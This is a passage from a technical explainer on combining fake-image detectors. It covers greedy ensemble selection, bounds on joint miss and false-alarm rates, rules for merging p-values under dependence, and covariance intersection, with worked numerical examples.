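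An operator can start with the best detector and repeatedly add whichever candidate most improves the current set. This procedure is called greedy because it never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it can miss detectors that are valuable only together. With few candidates, the operator can test every combination instead, since ten detectors form only 120 sets of three.

Turkmen and colleagues measure the improvement by mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the true class once the members' answers are known. They prove that picking the most accurate models is optimal if the models' errors are independent and equally common in both classes. When errors are correlated but remain equally common in both classes, the information that a candidate adds is

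information from the candidate alone − overlap between its answers and the chosen models' answers + overlap between its errors and their errors

The last term is positive because a combiner can exploit a predictable pattern of shared errors, for example by giving a correlated detector a negative weight. A rule that only penalises overlap between answers leaves out this term.

Turkmen and colleagues tested the greedy method on two sets of exam questions that they turned into true-or-false statements. They used 12 language models on the first set, which had 8,366 medical statements, and 13 on the second, which had 10,000 general statements. They chose the models and fit the combiner on 80% of the statements, then tested on the rest. The table shows the average error rates.

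| Statements | Models chosen | Most accurate models | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 5 | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| General | 4 | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| General | 6 | 14.9% | 14.1% |

On the medical statements, the four most accurate models all came from OpenAI. In the run Turkmen and colleagues describe, the greedy method chose two of these and then added Qwen3-235b, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were right only 73 to 77% of the time. Another rule, which penalised overlap between answers, put too much weight on avoiding overlap. By its third choice it had added a model that was right 67% of the time, and the combined error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

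If the averages can be trusted, the gains are real but small. A difference of 0.7 percentage points is about 12 statements in each medical test set, and repeated random splits of the same statements don't provide independent evidence. In one run, the best medical model alone had an error rate of about 17%, and combining the five most accurate models added almost no improvement. On a third task, classifying film reviews, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90, and choosing the models well helped even less.

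Adding more models eventually made the results worse. With all 13 models on the general statements, the error rate rose to 17.1%. The combiner learned the best answer for each pattern of outputs, and 13 yes/no outputs can form 8,192 patterns, more than the 8,000 statements available for fitting. A simpler combiner would probably have lost less accuracy.

An indirect measure of dependence can also lead to a poor choice of models. In *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) detect harmful German tweets with nine fine-tuned language models. They preferred groups of models that scored well in cross-validation and whose scores on the five parts of the data were only weakly correlated. That correlation is calculated from five scores per group and does not show which tweets the groups get wrong.

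The system came first on all four competition tasks, but this does not isolate the effect of the selection rule, and Steigerwald and colleagues ran no significance test. In classifying violent tweets, the internal estimate used for selection rose from 51.6 to 66.3 over six submissions, while the score on the hidden test fell from 53.4 to 51.1. The scoring weights every class equally, and one class had only 27 real training examples, so a few tweets could change the estimate considerably.

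Choosing the best of many combinations also favours those that did well by chance on the images used for the choice. An operator should therefore measure the chosen set's joint miss rate on new images, and compare the system with its best single detector after calibrating both on the same labels.

### Limits on joint misses without any assumption

An operator who knows only each detector's own miss rate can still limit the joint miss rate. If the miss rates are p₁ to p_n, then

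max(0, p₁ + … + p_n − (n − 1)) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, …, p_n)

These are the Fréchet bounds. The upper one holds because the best detector also misses every fake that all the detectors miss. The lower one holds because the share of fakes that at least one detector catches can't exceed the sum of the detectors' individual catch rates. On the StyleGAN faces, the Swin classifier misses 66.4% and the GenImage version of AIDE misses 50.4%, so the share that both miss is between 16.8% and 50.4%.

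If three detectors each miss 10% of fakes, the share that all three miss can be anywhere from 0 to 10%, compared with 0.1% if their errors are independent. The guaranteed miss rate is therefore no better than that of a single detector. A majority vote could do worse than one detector. Among 100 fakes, the three detectors make 30 misses in total, and a fake passes when at least two detectors miss it, so up to 15 fakes could pass.

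Under the rule "flag if any flags", false alarms are much easier to limit than misses. If each of three detectors wrongly flags 1% of genuine images, the system wrongly flags between 1% and 3%, however correlated their errors are. The operator can therefore guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 3%, but can't guarantee that adding detectors will reduce misses.

Measuring how often pairs of detectors miss the same fakes tightens the upper bound on the share that all the detectors miss. Any fake that gets past all the detectors also gets past every pair, so if some pair jointly misses 3% of fakes, the whole set can jointly miss no more than 3%.

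### Combining p-values

The limit on false alarms also holds for scores once the operator converts them to p-values. An image's p-value on a detector is the share of genuine images that score at least as high. To estimate it, the operator scores a reference set of genuine images and counts the new image as one of them. If 19 of 999 reference images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A genuine image from the same source gets a p-value of 0.02 or less at most 2% of the time. The method doesn't require fakes or calibrated scores.

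The merged value should have the same property. Fisher's method achieves this for independent detectors. With three detectors, let P be the product of the p-values and L = −ln P. Then

merged p-value = P × (1 + L + L²/2)

*Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) discusses rules that remain valid however the p-values depend on each other. The Bonferroni rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of detectors, and another rule doubles the mean p-value. The table compares the two on three images.

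| p-values | Fisher, if independent | Bonferroni | Twice the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.0007 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.001, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.60 |

Fisher's result for the first image is 60 times smaller than Bonferroni's, and that difference is justified only if the detectors are independent. If the three detectors were copies of one another, an operator who flagged images with a Fisher value below 0.001 would wrongly flag 2.4% of genuine images instead of 0.1%.

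The mean needs doubling because dependence between p-values can make their mean low too often. Suppose one detector's p-value is below 0.10 for a tenth of genuine images, as it should be, and for those images a second detector's p-value is always 0.10 minus the first. For all other images, the two are equal. Each p-value is valid, but their mean is exactly 0.05 for 10% of genuine images, and a valid p-value would be that low for at most 5%. Vovk and Wang credit Rüschendorf and, independently, Meng with proving that doubling always suffices and that no smaller factor does in general.

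The safe rules respond differently to a fooled detector. Bonferroni can still flag a fake if one detector gives it a small p-value and the others give it 1. With three detectors, twice the mean is at least 0.67 if any one of them gives a p-value of 1, so an attacker only has to fool one. The operator has to choose the rule in advance, because taking the smaller of the two results for each image breaks the guarantee.

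#### What the guarantee costs

*Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how combining p-values without assuming independence requires a stricter threshold, which catches fewer fakes. To limit false alarms to 1% with three independent detectors, the paper's formulas allow the operator to flag any image whose mean p-value is below 0.13. Without the assumption of independence, the threshold drops to 0.005. If the operator uses the smallest p-value instead of the mean, the threshold is about 0.0033 in both cases, although 0.01 would be safe if the detectors were identical.

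The table uses the Gaussian model of correlated scores to show how this affects misses. It assumes three equally good detectors with a separation of 2.5 and a false alarm limit of 1%.

| Rule | Misses, independent detectors | Misses, identical detectors |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 43% | 43% |
| Best rule for independent detectors | 2% | Not valid: 9% false alarms |
| Bonferroni | 20% | 58% |
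| Twice the mean | About 80% | 53% |

Bonferroni keeps much of the benefit of independent detectors, although it misses nearly nine times as many fakes as the best rule. Twice the mean requires all three p-values to be small, which hurts it most when the detectors are independent. If the detectors are identical, twice the mean does slightly better than Bonferroni, but both rules do worse than one detector alone. In Vovk and Wang's simulations, Bonferroni also had more power when the tests were nearly independent, and averages had more when the tests used very similar data.

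Some rules are less conservative than the doubled mean because they assume a little more. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives one for exchangeable p-values, whose joint distribution doesn't depend on the order of the detectors. The rule doubles the smallest of the running means, so 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 in that order give 0.02 instead of 0.04. Shuffling the detectors at random makes the p-values exchangeable, but the same image could then pass on one upload and fail on the next, which an attacker could exploit.

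The Cauchy combination method averages a transformation of the p-values and gives 0.016 for the same three. Chen, Liu and colleagues show that its threshold is the same whether the detectors are independent or identical. This makes the method less sensitive to dependence than Fisher's, but the threshold is not guaranteed to hold for every kind of dependence between those extremes.

### Covariance intersection

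Some detectors estimate a quantity, such as the log-odds that an image is fake, and report how large their error is likely to be. If the operator knows the error variances v₁ and v₂ but not the correlation between the errors, the best weights are unknown. Covariance intersection replaces the variances with v₁/ω and v₂/(1 − ω), where ω is between 0 and 1, and then combines the estimates as if their errors were independent. The reported variance v satisfies

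1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂

The true variance cannot exceed v, whatever the correlation. For normally distributed estimates, this calculation is the same as logarithmic pooling with weights ω and 1 − ω.

Ajgl and Straka, in *Linear Fusion under Random Correlation of Estimation Errors*, give an example with variances of 4 and 1. If the errors are independent, the best weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined variance is 0.8. With the same weights and a correlation of ρ, the variance is

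0.8 + 0.64ρ

The ratio of the combination's variance to the better estimate's variance exceeds 1 when the correlation ρ is above about 0.31, so the combination is then worse than the better estimate alone. At ρ = 1 the ratio reaches 1.44. Because the length of a confidence interval scales with the square root of the variance, an interval that allows for every correlation would have to be 20% longer than the interval for the better estimate.

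For a single quantity, covariance intersection gives its lowest reported variance when it puts all the weight on the better estimate. In this example, that variance is 1 instead of the 0.8 achievable if the errors were independent, so the operator gets the guarantee but loses the whole benefit of the second detector. The method is more useful for estimates with several components, such as a position, because each source may be more precise in a different direction.

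Ajgl and Straka look for a compromise in which the operator specifies how likely each correlation is. In their example, they assume that every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely, which brings the average variance back to 0.8. For detectors that examine the same image, negative correlations are probably much rarer than positive ones, so this assumption would make the combination look more precise than it is.
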